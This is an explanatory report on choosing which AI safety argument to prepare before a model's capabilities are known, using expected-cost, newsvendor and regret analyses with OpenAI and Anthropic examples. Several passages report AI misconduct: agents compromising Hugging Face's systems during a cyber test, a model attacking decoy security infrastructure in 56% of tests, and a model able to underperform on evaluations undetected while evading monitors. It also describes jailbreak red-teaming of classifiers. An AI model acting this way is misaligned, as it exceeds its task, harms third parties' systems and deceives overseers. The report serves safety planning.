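# Choosing which AI safety argument to prepare when a model's capabilities are only forecast

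## Why the safety argument must be chosen before the model is finished

Before a company deploys a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, it needs a reason to believe that the model will not cause serious harm. That reason depends on what the model can do. If the model is too weak to help anyone break into a power grid's computers, test results showing that weakness may be enough. If the model could manage the break-in, the company has to show that protections around the model would prevent it, or that the model reliably would not try.

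Work on a safety argument often has to start before the model is finished, because some arguments take longer to prepare than the time between the end of training and the planned release. At that stage the company has only a forecast of the model's capabilities, so it must guess which argument or arguments to prepare. Little published research addresses this choice directly. The relevant material comes from research on safety arguments in general, decisions that AI companies made in 2025 and 2026, the track record of forecasts, and an older theory of planning under uncertainty.

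### What a safety case contains

Engineers in other dangerous industries set out such reasons in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the aviation, rail and offshore oil industries now use them too.

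A safety case has four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In one example from Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are claims that together imply the system meets the objectives. The evidence (test results, expert judgement, records of how protections performed) supports those claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model and how far the model may change before someone has to write a new case.

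A developer writing a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and critics in the older industries blame them for false assurance, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. They have a more modest use here, because a developer writing one has to say which argument it is relying on.

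### Three arguments about one risk

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted safety arguments into four kinds and expected developers to move from one to the next as models grew stronger. An inability argument is that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. A safeguards argument, which they call control, is that a capable model is safe because protections around it prevent serious harm. A trustworthiness argument is that a capable model is safe because it will not try to cause harm. The fourth kind, deference, relies on the judgement of AI advisers, but developers would first need a trustworthiness argument for those advisers.

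*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyber misuse, where someone uses a model to break into other people's computer systems. It starts from the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one such route, a person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The template turns the necessary skills into proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers then measure performance, with the model working alone or helping a person. If the non-expert with the model still falls short of a cybersecurity apprentice, and if the tasks are a fair stand-in for real attacks, the model adds no unacceptable risk by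 that route.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that would give attackers real help, so an inability argument is no longer possible. The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers (smaller models that flag harmful content), checks customers' identities and bans offenders. A red team attacks these protections by trying to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each success takes. A numerical model uses those times to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up, and from that the level of risk. Testing continues after release because the developer has to repair a failing protection (within a month, in the example) before risk passes the agreed limit.

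OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains evidence of this sort for a real model, GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. To complete the argument, one would also want to know how long an attacker needs to get a harmful request through and how much the other layers then catch.

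A trustworthiness argument must also address the risk that a model will attack systems without being asked to. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then planted decoy targets in the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would neglect its assigned task and go after the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is good evidence of how the models behave in tests, but it is harder to establish that they will behave the same way in use. One reason for caution, reported in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), is that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, so its case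 relied on both trustworthiness and safeguards.

The line between these two kinds is blurred anyway. The worked example in Clymer et al. (2025) counts refusal training as a safeguard, while the scheme in Clymer et al. (2024) counts resistance to jailbreaks as trustworthy behaviour.

### Capability thresholds

Developers need a rule for when an inability argument stops being enough. They usually set a capability threshold in advance. If a model's abilities exceed it, the developer must have stronger protections or a different argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds for cybersecurity.

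A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a stated goal.

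At the High level, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and protections against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical level, it also requires protections during development, regardless of its plans for release. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified protections that would meet the Critical standard. The safety argument for a model at this level is therefore due during training, before the model is finished.

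Neither level requires one particular kind of argument. For example, OpenAI lists claims of all three kinds for guarding against misalignment: that the model cannot carry out such tasks on its own, that oversight would catch it, or that it consistently acts on human values.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as its first Critical model about seven months later, on 1 September. A more specialised Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November for vetted customers only, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If a safety argument for a Critical model takes longer than seven months to prepare, OpenAI would have had to start it before it had any High model in use to finish in time for Astra.

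### When the evidence arrives

A developer learns about a model's capability in steps. During training, the developer can save and test checkpoints, which are partly trained versions of the model.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer knows about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer settles the size, data and dates of the training run | A forecast, based on earlier models and planned computing power |
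| Pretraining | The model learns from a very large body of data | The forecast, plus early checkpoint results |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks | Checkpoint results closer to the final ability |
| Testing | Staff and outside testers examine the finished model | Final test results |
| Internal use | Employees and in-house AI agents work with the model | Test results and observed behaviour |
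| Release | Customers get access | The same, plus whatever users discover |

The stages overlap in practice, and each can need its own protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated environments for models under research. It describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for release.

The decisive evidence about Astra came late. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could no longer rule out Critical capability. It confirmed the level on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed development that summer, with a two-week pause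 in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Even so, 27 days would probably have been too short if OpenAI had not been strengthening its cyber protections with each launch since February.

### Why some arguments take longer

A safety argument's lead time is the time from starting to prepare it to having it ready and reviewed. For an inability argument, this is mostly the time it takes to run tests. Someone has to design the tasks and fine-tune the model on them, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a poor attempt to draw it out, but the methods exist and the tests can be reused on later models. Buhl and colleagues already called such arguments relatively well established in 2024. But if the finished model is capable, the argument is false, no matter how carefully the developer prepared it.

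A safeguards argument needs protections that are already built and that people other than their builders have attacked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places the switch to this argument at the point where a model has dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI warned in its framework that reliable safeguards require more planning and coordination than measuring capabilities does. If an attack succeeds, engineers have to repair the protections and test them again, so the finish date is hard to set. But once a developer has a working set of protections, later models may need few new ones.

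The time needed to prepare a trustworthiness argument may have no upper limit. Clymer and colleagues discussed showing that the model is not feigning good behaviour while it waits for a chance to misbehave, or finding out from its internal workings whether it represents its own actions as harmless. They thought both approaches would probably require fundamental research advances. Testing has advanced since 2024, and by September 2026 OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. Such an evaluation takes a predictable number of days to run, but showing that passing it predicts good behaviour in the world is still a research problem, and that research may not succeed.

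AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, defended starting early on safety arguments for much stronger models against the objection that progress might level off before severe risks appeared. It argued that uncertainty is a reason to prepare for both possibilities. Astra has greatly weakened the objection, at least for cyber capability.

Outside review adds to the lead time of every safety argument. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that outside evaluators and red teams prepare better if they know when training will end. He suggests that companies disclose, before a run starts, its expected dates, the capability level they expect, and how many weeks evaluators will have. If the model's capabilities differ from the developer's forecast, reviewers may have booked the wrong specialists. Developers also have to arrange access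 for reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a November 2026 account of work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, covers the scope of the assessments, a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and rules for publication.

If a developer needs a safety argument by date $D$ and its lead time is $L$, work has to begin by $D - L$. Suppose, for illustration, that training starts in January and the company wants its staff using the model at the beginning of September. Work on a safeguards argument with a six-month lead time has to start by the beginning of March. If the first informative checkpoint comes in May, the company has to commit two months before seeing that checkpoint. An inability argument that takes six weeks can wait until late July. Whenever the first informative checkpoint comes after $D - L$, the developer has to act on a forecast or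 accept a delay.

### What a forecast offers, and the choice it leaves

A capability forecast is a probability distribution over what the model will be able to do when it is finished. Suppose that in March the company forecasts a 55% chance that the model will be below High, a 35% chance that it will be High, and a 10% chance that it will be Critical. If $C$ is the finished model's capability, the $q$-quantile of the forecast is the lowest level $x$ for which $P(C \le x) \ge q$. The median (the 50th percentile) is "below High", because that level alone has a 55% chance. The 90th percentile is High, because 55% and 35% add up to 90%. The 95th percentile is Critical.

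A company that prepares for the median will therefore work on an inability argument, and one that prepares for the 90th percentile will work on a safeguards argument. A company that prepares for the 95th percentile needs protections in place during training, and quite possibly evidence of trustworthiness as well. If the company had put the chance of Critical at 4% and the chance of High at 41%, the 95th percentile would have been High. A difference that small can greatly change how much work the company has to do, which is a problem if forecasts are unreliable at the top end.

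The company can over-prepare, building an argument that the finished model turns out not to need, or it can end up with an unready model, one that is finished before the argument it needs exists. The right balance depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. Developers have four main options. They can prepare for a high forecast, choosing an upper quantile and building the argument that a model at that level would need. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI took a similar approach when it began planning as though each new model could reach High. Developers can also prepare several arguments at once and finish whichever the model turns out to need. They can wait to commit until checkpoint results from the partly trained model have narrowed the forecast. Or they can finish training and hold the model back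 until the right argument is ready.

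## Comparing the options by expected cost

A company can compare its options by expected cost. For each plan, it multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Economists long ago solved a simpler version of this problem, in which a shop has to order stock before it knows how many customers will come. A company that wants to prepare for a high forecast can start with their solution to decide how high that forecast should be.

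### The newsvendor rule

A newspaper seller who buys too many papers in the morning cannot return them, so she loses what she paid for the extras. If she buys too few, she loses the profit on each missed sale. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) gave this problem its modern form, in which an organisation knows the probability distribution of demand and pays a penalty when its stock runs out. The paper's idea of an inventory could include reserves of manpower and stand-by devices, and a safety argument prepared in advance is similar.

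Suppose that capability runs along a numerical scale. Let $C$ be the level the finished model reaches and $q$ the level the company has prepared for. Each unit of over-preparing costs $c_o$, and each unit of shortfall costs $c_u$. The expected cost of preparing up to $q$ is

$$G(q) = c_o\,E[\max(q-C,\,0)] + c_u\,E[\max(C-q,\,0)].$$

To find the best $q$, consider preparing for one small unit more. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that the model ends up at or below $q$. With probability $F(q)$ the extra unit is a waste, which costs $c_o$. With probability $1-F(q)$ the model needs it, which saves $c_u$. The company should keep going as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected waste. As $q$ rises, the saving shrinks and the waste grows, so the best stopping point is where they are equal:

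$$c_u\,(1-F(q^*)) = c_o\,F(q^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) calls this ratio the critical quantile. If a unit of shortfall costs nine times as much as a unit of over-preparing, the ratio is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the company should prepare for the 90th percentile of its forecast. It should prepare for the median if the two cost the same, and for the 99th percentile if a shortfall costs 99 times as much.

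When capability is divided into a few levels, the company prepares for the lowest level whose cumulative probability reaches the ratio. In the earlier forecast, the model has a 90% chance of ending up at High or below. The company therefore prepares for High if the cost ratio is exactly nine to one, and for Critical if it is any higher.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the penalty that a chosen probability of running out implies. Before 1951, some writers on inventories had fixed an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that doing so implicitly sets a penalty for running out, and they suggested using each number to check the other. In one of their examples, demand is roughly normal and the penalty is the same however large the shortage. A 5% chance of running out then implies a penalty of about 10 times the cost of stocking one more unit, and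 a 0.3% chance implies about 100 times. An AI company that says it prepares for the 90th percentile can do the same check. Under the newsvendor rule, it is acting as if a shortfall were nine times as bad as over-preparing. If its managers think a shortfall is a thousand times as bad, the 90th percentile is too low.

The rule fits newspapers better than it fits AI models, though. A newspaper seller observes demand every day, and much of the research in the survey is about how well she can do with a sample of past demand without knowing the true distribution. A developer finishes only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last.

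Unlike the seller, the company also has to work out the cost of each plan separately. Each extra paper the seller buys reduces her shortage by one, but half a trustworthiness argument is useless, and even a complete safeguards argument may not be enough for a model that needs a trustworthiness argument.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are there to show how the calculation works, and real costs may be very different. A company is 40 weeks from finishing a model. The model will need one of three arguments:

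| Argument the model needs | Probability | Preparation cost | Lead time | Cost if work starts only at completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.6 | $2m | 4 weeks | 2 + 4 × 10 = $42m |
| Safeguards | 0.3 | $20m | 20 weeks | 20 + 20 × 10 = $220m |
| Trustworthiness | 0.1 | $60m | 40 weeks | 60 + 40 × 10 = $460m |

The last column includes $10m for every week that the finished model sits idle. As soon as training ends, final tests show which argument the model needs. If that argument is not ready, the company starts it then and holds the model back until the argument is finished. The company can work on several arguments at once, and it pays the full cost of any argument it starts.

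Suppose first that the arguments are separate, so that each covers only its own level of capability. A company that prepares only the inability argument spends $2m now. It has a 30% chance of a further $220m bill and a 10% chance of a $460m one. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 220 + 0.1 × 460 = 2 + 66 + 46 = $114m. The other plans work the same way:

| What the company starts now | Spending now ($m) | Expected later cost ($m) | Expected total ($m) |
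|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 25.2 + 66 + 46 | 137.2 |
| Inability only | 2 | 66 + 46 | 114 |
| Inability and safeguards | 22 | 46 | 68 |
| All three | 82 | 0 | 82 |

The plan with the lowest expected cost is to prepare the first two arguments. Adding the safeguards argument costs $20m and saves an expected $66m. Adding the trustworthiness argument costs another $60m and saves an expected $46m, so the company is better off accepting the risk of not having it ready.

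That second comparison is fairly close. The trustworthiness argument would be worth preparing if the chance of needing it were above 60/460 (about 13%) instead of 10%, or if an idle week cost more than $13.5m. A company is unlikely to know either number that precisely.

Now suppose the arguments are nested, meaning that the one prepared for a more capable model also covers a less capable one. Real safety arguments may not be nested, but if they are, the company needs to prepare only one. The safeguards argument has an expected cost of $20m + 0.1 × $460m = $66m. The trustworthiness argument costs $60m whatever happens, so it is the cheapest plan.

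The newsvendor rule gives the same answer. Preparing a trustworthiness argument instead of a safeguards argument wastes $40m if the model does not need it. If the model does need it, the company pays $60m instead of $480m, saving $420m. The critical quantile is therefore 420/(420 + 40) = 0.913. Under the forecast, there is a 90% chance that the model will need safeguards or less. This is just below 0.913, so the company should prepare the trustworthiness argument. If the chance of needing trustworthiness were below 8.7%, it should stop at safeguards.

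### Adding a checkpoint

The company in the example can also test a checkpoint 12 weeks before completion. Assume for now that the test always correctly identifies which argument the finished model will need. Suppose also that the arguments are separate again, and that the company doesn't start preparing any of them until it has the result.

If the company waits and the model turns out to need an inability argument, 12 weeks is plenty and the company pays $2m. If the model needs a safeguards argument, the work finishes 8 weeks late and costs 20 + 8 × 10 = $100m. If it needs a trustworthiness argument, the work finishes 28 weeks late and costs 60 + 28 × 10 = $340m. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 340 = 1.2 + 30 + 34 = $65.2m.

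The company can lower its expected cost by starting the safeguards argument now and leaving the other two until the checkpoint. The expected total is $55.2m: $20m spent now on the safeguards argument, 0.6 × $2m = $1.2m for the inability argument, and 0.1 × $340m = $34m for the trustworthiness argument.

Real tests make mistakes, and the most worrying one is to miss an ability that the model has. Suppose that 30% of the time the checkpoint misreads a model at either of the two higher levels as one at the lowest. The company then prepares an inability argument for $2m, discovers the mistake at completion and starts again, for a total of $222m if the model needs safeguards and $462m if it needs trustworthiness. The expected cost of waiting becomes

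$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3\,(0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 222) + 0.1\,(0.7 \times 340 + 0.3 \times 462) = 79.8,$$

in millions of dollars. For the mixed plan, which starts safeguards now, it becomes

$$20 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1\,(0.7 \times 340 + 0.3 \times 462) = 59.0.$$

| Plan | Perfect checkpoint ($m) | Checkpoint with 30% misreadings ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the checkpoint | 65.2 | 79.8 |
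| Start safeguards now, the rest at the checkpoint | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| Prepare inability and safeguards now, ignore the checkpoint | 68 | 68 |
| Prepare all three now | 82 | 82 |

In this example, a company that has waited should take a low reading at face value, even if it knows its checkpoint is unreliable. After a low reading, there is still a 12.5% chance that the model needs safeguards, but starting the safeguards argument just in case would add $2.5m to the company's expected cost.

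Pure waiting is better than preparing the first two arguments without checkpoint results only if those results are wrong for fewer than about 6% of the more capable models. The mixed plan is much less sensitive to these errors, because the company already has a safeguards argument if a misclassified model needs one.

The company can save more if it can stop work partway. The safeguards argument takes 20 weeks, so the company could start it 8 weeks before the checkpoint and abandon it if the result shows the model does not need it. If spending is spread evenly over the 20 weeks, only $8m is at risk. With a perfect checkpoint, the expected cost falls to 8 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 340 = $46.8m.

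### What the information is worth

The expected saving from a checkpoint is called the value of information. For someone who cares only about average costs, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it as the expected monetary benefit of learning an outcome before choosing. The company's best plan costs $68m without a checkpoint and $55.2m with a perfect one, so a perfect checkpoint is worth $12.8m. A checkpoint with 30% misreadings is worth $9.0m. The company should not pay more than this value for the test, including the cost of any pause in training.

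*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* separates the value of removing all uncertainty from the value of collecting a particular set of data. In the example, a company that learned today which argument it would need could prepare only that one. Its expected cost would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = $13.2m, so perfect information today is worth 68 − 13.2 = $54.8m. The perfect checkpoint gives the company the same information 28 weeks later, when it is worth only $12.8m.

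So lateness costs the company $42m, while a 30% rate of misreadings costs it less than $4m. In this example, the company would gain more from testing earlier than from testing better. Imagine a checkpoint at 20 weeks before completion that still misreads 30% of the more capable models. At that point the company can still finish a safeguards argument on time, so after a low reading it should start both the inability and the safeguards arguments. After any other reading, it should start only the argument indicated. The expected cost is

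$$0.6 \times 22 + 0.09 \times 22 + 0.03 \times 482 + 0.21 \times 20 + 0.07 \times 260 = 52.0.$$

The first three terms cover the low readings, both correct and incorrect. This early, unreliable checkpoint is worth about $16m, more than the perfect one at 12 weeks. The perfect one would be worth more if earlier tests were much less accurate than assumed, as they may well be.

Toxicologists have a similar problem, because a more informative test of a chemical can take longer. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* includes a test's duration and cost in its value, and compares it with an imaginary instant test. An AI company could value its checkpoints the same way.

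Information about the model's capabilities is worth less when the arguments are nested, because one argument can cover every case. The best plan without a checkpoint then costs $60m. With a perfect checkpoint, the company can start safeguards now and add trustworthiness only if needed, at an expected cost of 20 + 0.1 × 340 = $54m. The checkpoint is therefore worth $6m, or $2.4m with a 30% misreading rate.

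### Costs that fall on other people

So far, the company has borne all the costs and has always held the model back until the right argument was ready. Now suppose that if the model needs a trustworthiness argument that isn't ready, there is a 10% chance that the company releases the model anyway, perhaps because managers give in to commercial pressure. Such a release does $10bn of harm.

The model needs this argument with probability 0.1, so the extra expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × $10bn = $100m. With a perfect checkpoint, the mixed plan goes from $55.2m to $155.2m. Preparing the first two arguments goes from $68m to $168m. Preparing all three still costs $82m, because the company is never without the argument it needs, and it is now the cheapest of these plans by a wide margin. (Strictly, a company that releases early also avoids some delay and preparation costs, but that would take at most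 $3.4m off the mixed plan.)

Preparing all three is cheaper than the mixed plan once the chance of a bad release passes about 2.7%, so the chance does not have to be as high as 10%.

But the company may not see it this way, because most of the $10bn could fall on other people. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI system causes a security breach with probability $p$. In a breach, the firm loses $L$ and outsiders lose $e$ times as much. The firm counts an expected loss of $pL$, while the expected loss to society is $(1+e)\,pL$. In this model, firms deploy at least as much AI as would be best for society, and sometimes more.

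In the worked example, the mixed plan saves the company 82 − 55.2 = $26.8m compared with preparing all three. The expected harm is $100m, so the mixed plan looks cheaper to the company if it would bear less than about 27% of that harm itself ($e$ greater than about 2.7). Two companies with the same forecast and the same costs could therefore choose different plans just because one cares more about outsiders or expects to be sued.

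The company's share is likely to be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI firms do not account for the costs of catastrophic risk when they decide on release and scaling.

The closest published calculation assumes a much more public-spirited company. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company that can give a new model to defenders before attackers get it, so that defenders can find and patch software flaws. The company's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost for every week of delay. For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the paper finds that the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks.

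Compared with immediate public release, the head start raises the defenders' welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks through one completely unpatched flaw. The 24-week delay costs the company 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units. A company would therefore prefer immediate release to the full delay if it gave the defenders' welfare less than about a third of the weight it gave its own costs, though it might still choose a shorter delay.

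These numbers are rough. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values for the weekly cost of delay and picked one that made the decision non-trivial, rather than measuring it. Their estimates of the models' abilities came from a panel of simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The company in their analysis also knows what its model can do, so it doesn't need to forecast. But the comparison has the same form as the one in the worked example, and the answer again depends on how much weight the company gives to the welfare of others.

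A regulator could try to close the gap with a financial penalty. In a model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must deposit money before deploying a very advanced system. It forfeits the deposit if it deploys without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. A larger deposit raises the developer's threshold for deploying.

In the worked example, the overall chance of a release without the argument is 1%, so the deposit would have to be about $2.7bn to offset the $26.8m that the mixed plan saves. That is a lot of money to tie up, even for a large AI company. A company facing such a loss might also become less likely to release early, which would be good but would make preparing all three less attractive again.

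Another problem with ordinary liability is that a company that supplies a model to other firms may pass its liability on to them through higher access fees, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds. Whether more liability leads to more investment in safety then depends on the kind of costs accidents cause.

Companies also don't agree on how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists developers' inconsistent use of risk acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem. Without a common standard, each company chooses its own value for the harm, and that choice can determine which plan has the lowest expected cost.

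### When the probabilities are not credible

Everything above depends on the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A company might reasonably doubt that its forecasters can tell a 10% chance from a 15% one, and in the example that difference would change the best plan. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes two rules for a decision-maker who has no credible probabilities.

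Under the maximin rule, the company chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the minimax-regret rule, it chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given situation is how much more it costs than the best plan for that situation.

With perfect hindsight, the company in the example would have prepared exactly the right argument, for $2m, $20m or $60m. Subtracting these amounts from what each plan costs gives the following regrets, in millions of dollars, with separate arguments and leaving aside the harm to others:

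| Plan | Model needs inability | Model needs safeguards | Model needs trustworthiness | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start nothing until completion | 40 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Inability only | 0 | 202 | 402 | 402 |
| Inability and safeguards | 20 | 2 | 422 | 422 |
| Wait for a perfect checkpoint | 0 | 80 | 280 | 280 |
| Safeguards now, the rest at a perfect checkpoint | 20 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
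| All three | 80 | 62 | 22 | 80 |

For example, if the company prepares inability and safeguards and the model needs trustworthiness, it pays 22 + 460 = $482m. It could have paid $60m, so its regret is $422m. Preparing all three has a largest regret of $80m, and no other combination does better. Preparing inability and safeguards has the lowest expected cost without a checkpoint, but the largest regret in the table.

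Maximin also selects all three arguments here, but it and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose the trustworthiness argument cost $450m to prepare instead of $60m. Preparing all three would then cost $472m regardless of how capable the model turned out to be. Under maximin, the company would still prepare them all, because waiting for the checkpoint could cost as much as $730m. Under minimax regret, which counts the cost of over-preparing, it would wait. Its largest regret from waiting would be $280m, compared with $470m if it prepared all three and the model turned out to be weak.

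Both rules ignore probabilities. If the chance of needing a trustworthiness argument were one in ten thousand, the regret table would be the same, and the company would still spend $60m on that argument. The company has to make a difficult judgement about which outcomes to list as possible, instead of how likely each one is. The table also doesn't help if the finished model needs an argument that nobody listed.

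Another odd feature of regret, discussed in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), is that adding a new plan can change which of the old plans is best, even if the company would never choose the new one. This happens because regret is measured against the best available plan in each situation. If a new plan does better than every old plan in one situation but terribly in the others, it raises the regret of all the old plans there.

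The same paper proposes a middle way that suits a company with some trust in its forecasters. The company weights several forecasts by credibility, giving the most credible a weight of 1. It then works out each plan's expected regret under each forecast, multiplies that regret by the forecast's weight, and chooses the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

Suppose the company's main forecast is still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but a more worried team puts the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring the checkpoint, preparing inability and safeguards has an expected regret of $54.8m under the main forecast and $95m under the team's forecast. Preparing all three has an expected regret of $68.8m under the main forecast and $63m under the team's. The company should therefore prepare all three if it gives the team's forecast a weight above about 0.30, and only the first two if it gives it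 less. It can choose that weight without settling which forecast is right.

*Coping with Inductive Risk* also shows that minimax regret can favour diversifying. If a health planner does not know which of two treatments is better, she minimises her maximum regret by giving some patients one treatment and some the other, which limits the damage from being wrong about either. In the table above, the same rule recommends preparing several safety arguments at once. But the model stays idle until one argument is finished, so a half-finished argument brings no benefit, whereas treating half of the patients does half of the good. A company that spreads a fixed number of staff over three arguments may finish all of them late. The example in the table avoids this only by assuming that the company can hire enough people to work on all three at full speed.

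## The case for preparing for a high forecast

A company that thinks being unready is much worse than over-preparing should prepare for more capability than it expects. It picks an upper quantile of its forecast, say the 90th percentile, and works out which capability threshold a model at that level would cross. It then prepares the argument it would need above that threshold, and treats the finished model as if it had crossed the threshold. If later tests clearly show that the model falls short, the company can relax its protections. It has to do this separately for each kind of risk, because a model can be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in cybersecurity.

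In the earlier example, where the forecast is made in March, a company that prepares for the 90th percentile has a safeguards argument ready by September. If it prepared for the median instead and the model turned out to be High, it would start the same six months of work around the end of August and finish in February.

### Why aim high

The newsvendor rule favours a high percentile whenever a shortfall is expensive, and it probably understates the case. An unsold newspaper is worthless the next day, but safeguards that this model does not need may be what the next one needs. Suppose a shortfall costs nine times as much as over-preparing, so that the rule selects the 90th percentile. If there is an 80% chance that the next model will need the extra protections anyway, the expected waste falls to a fifth of what it was. The critical quantile becomes 9/(9 + 0.2) = 0.978, and the company should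 prepare for roughly the 98th percentile. (This leaves out the cost of maintaining the safeguards, and assumes that they still work on the next model.)

Long preparations are also hard to speed up, because every successful attack on the protections means another round of repairs and tests. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), engineers can often fix a new jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting existing classifiers. If the attack reveals a fundamental weakness, they may need weeks or months to develop a new defence. Building protections therefore takes much longer than switching them off, which a company can do in an afternoon.

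Finally, a company that has the higher level's protections ready can release a model while a test result is still unclear and continue investigating afterwards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Without the protections ready, the people deciding would have to settle the question before the release date, and they would have a reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

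### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed this approach in 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding against opportunistic theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

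A model crossed one of the ASL-3 thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 protections to any model that crossed this threshold, and also to any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below it, so uncertainty led to stronger protections.

In February 2025, Anthropic forecast a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections, but gave no number. The forecast appeared in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the technical report that accompanies the model). After that launch, the company decided to put the protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections in place early and expected their first version to need a lot of fixing.

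By May, Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its secure computers, so that copying the very large file of weights would take a thief long enough for someone to notice. Another requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic had 5.2% of its staff working on security, just inside the 5–10% its policy anticipated.

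Anthropic had built Constitutional Classifiers to guard against misuse. They scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Before launch, Anthropic tested them on the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by paying outsiders to try to get past them.

More evidence came from a public challenge in which participants tried to get past an earlier version of the classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. This is encouraging, but Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust. At launch they also covered only biological weapons. Early preparation had given the company a working method and a lot of practice, but it still had to test the release version at the end.

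The test results for Claude Opus 4 itself were mixed. Anthropic reported these, among others:

| Test | Where the line was | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| How much access to the model improved people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| First multi-step virology task | ASL-3 unnecessary below 0.5, necessary above 0.8 | 0.83 |
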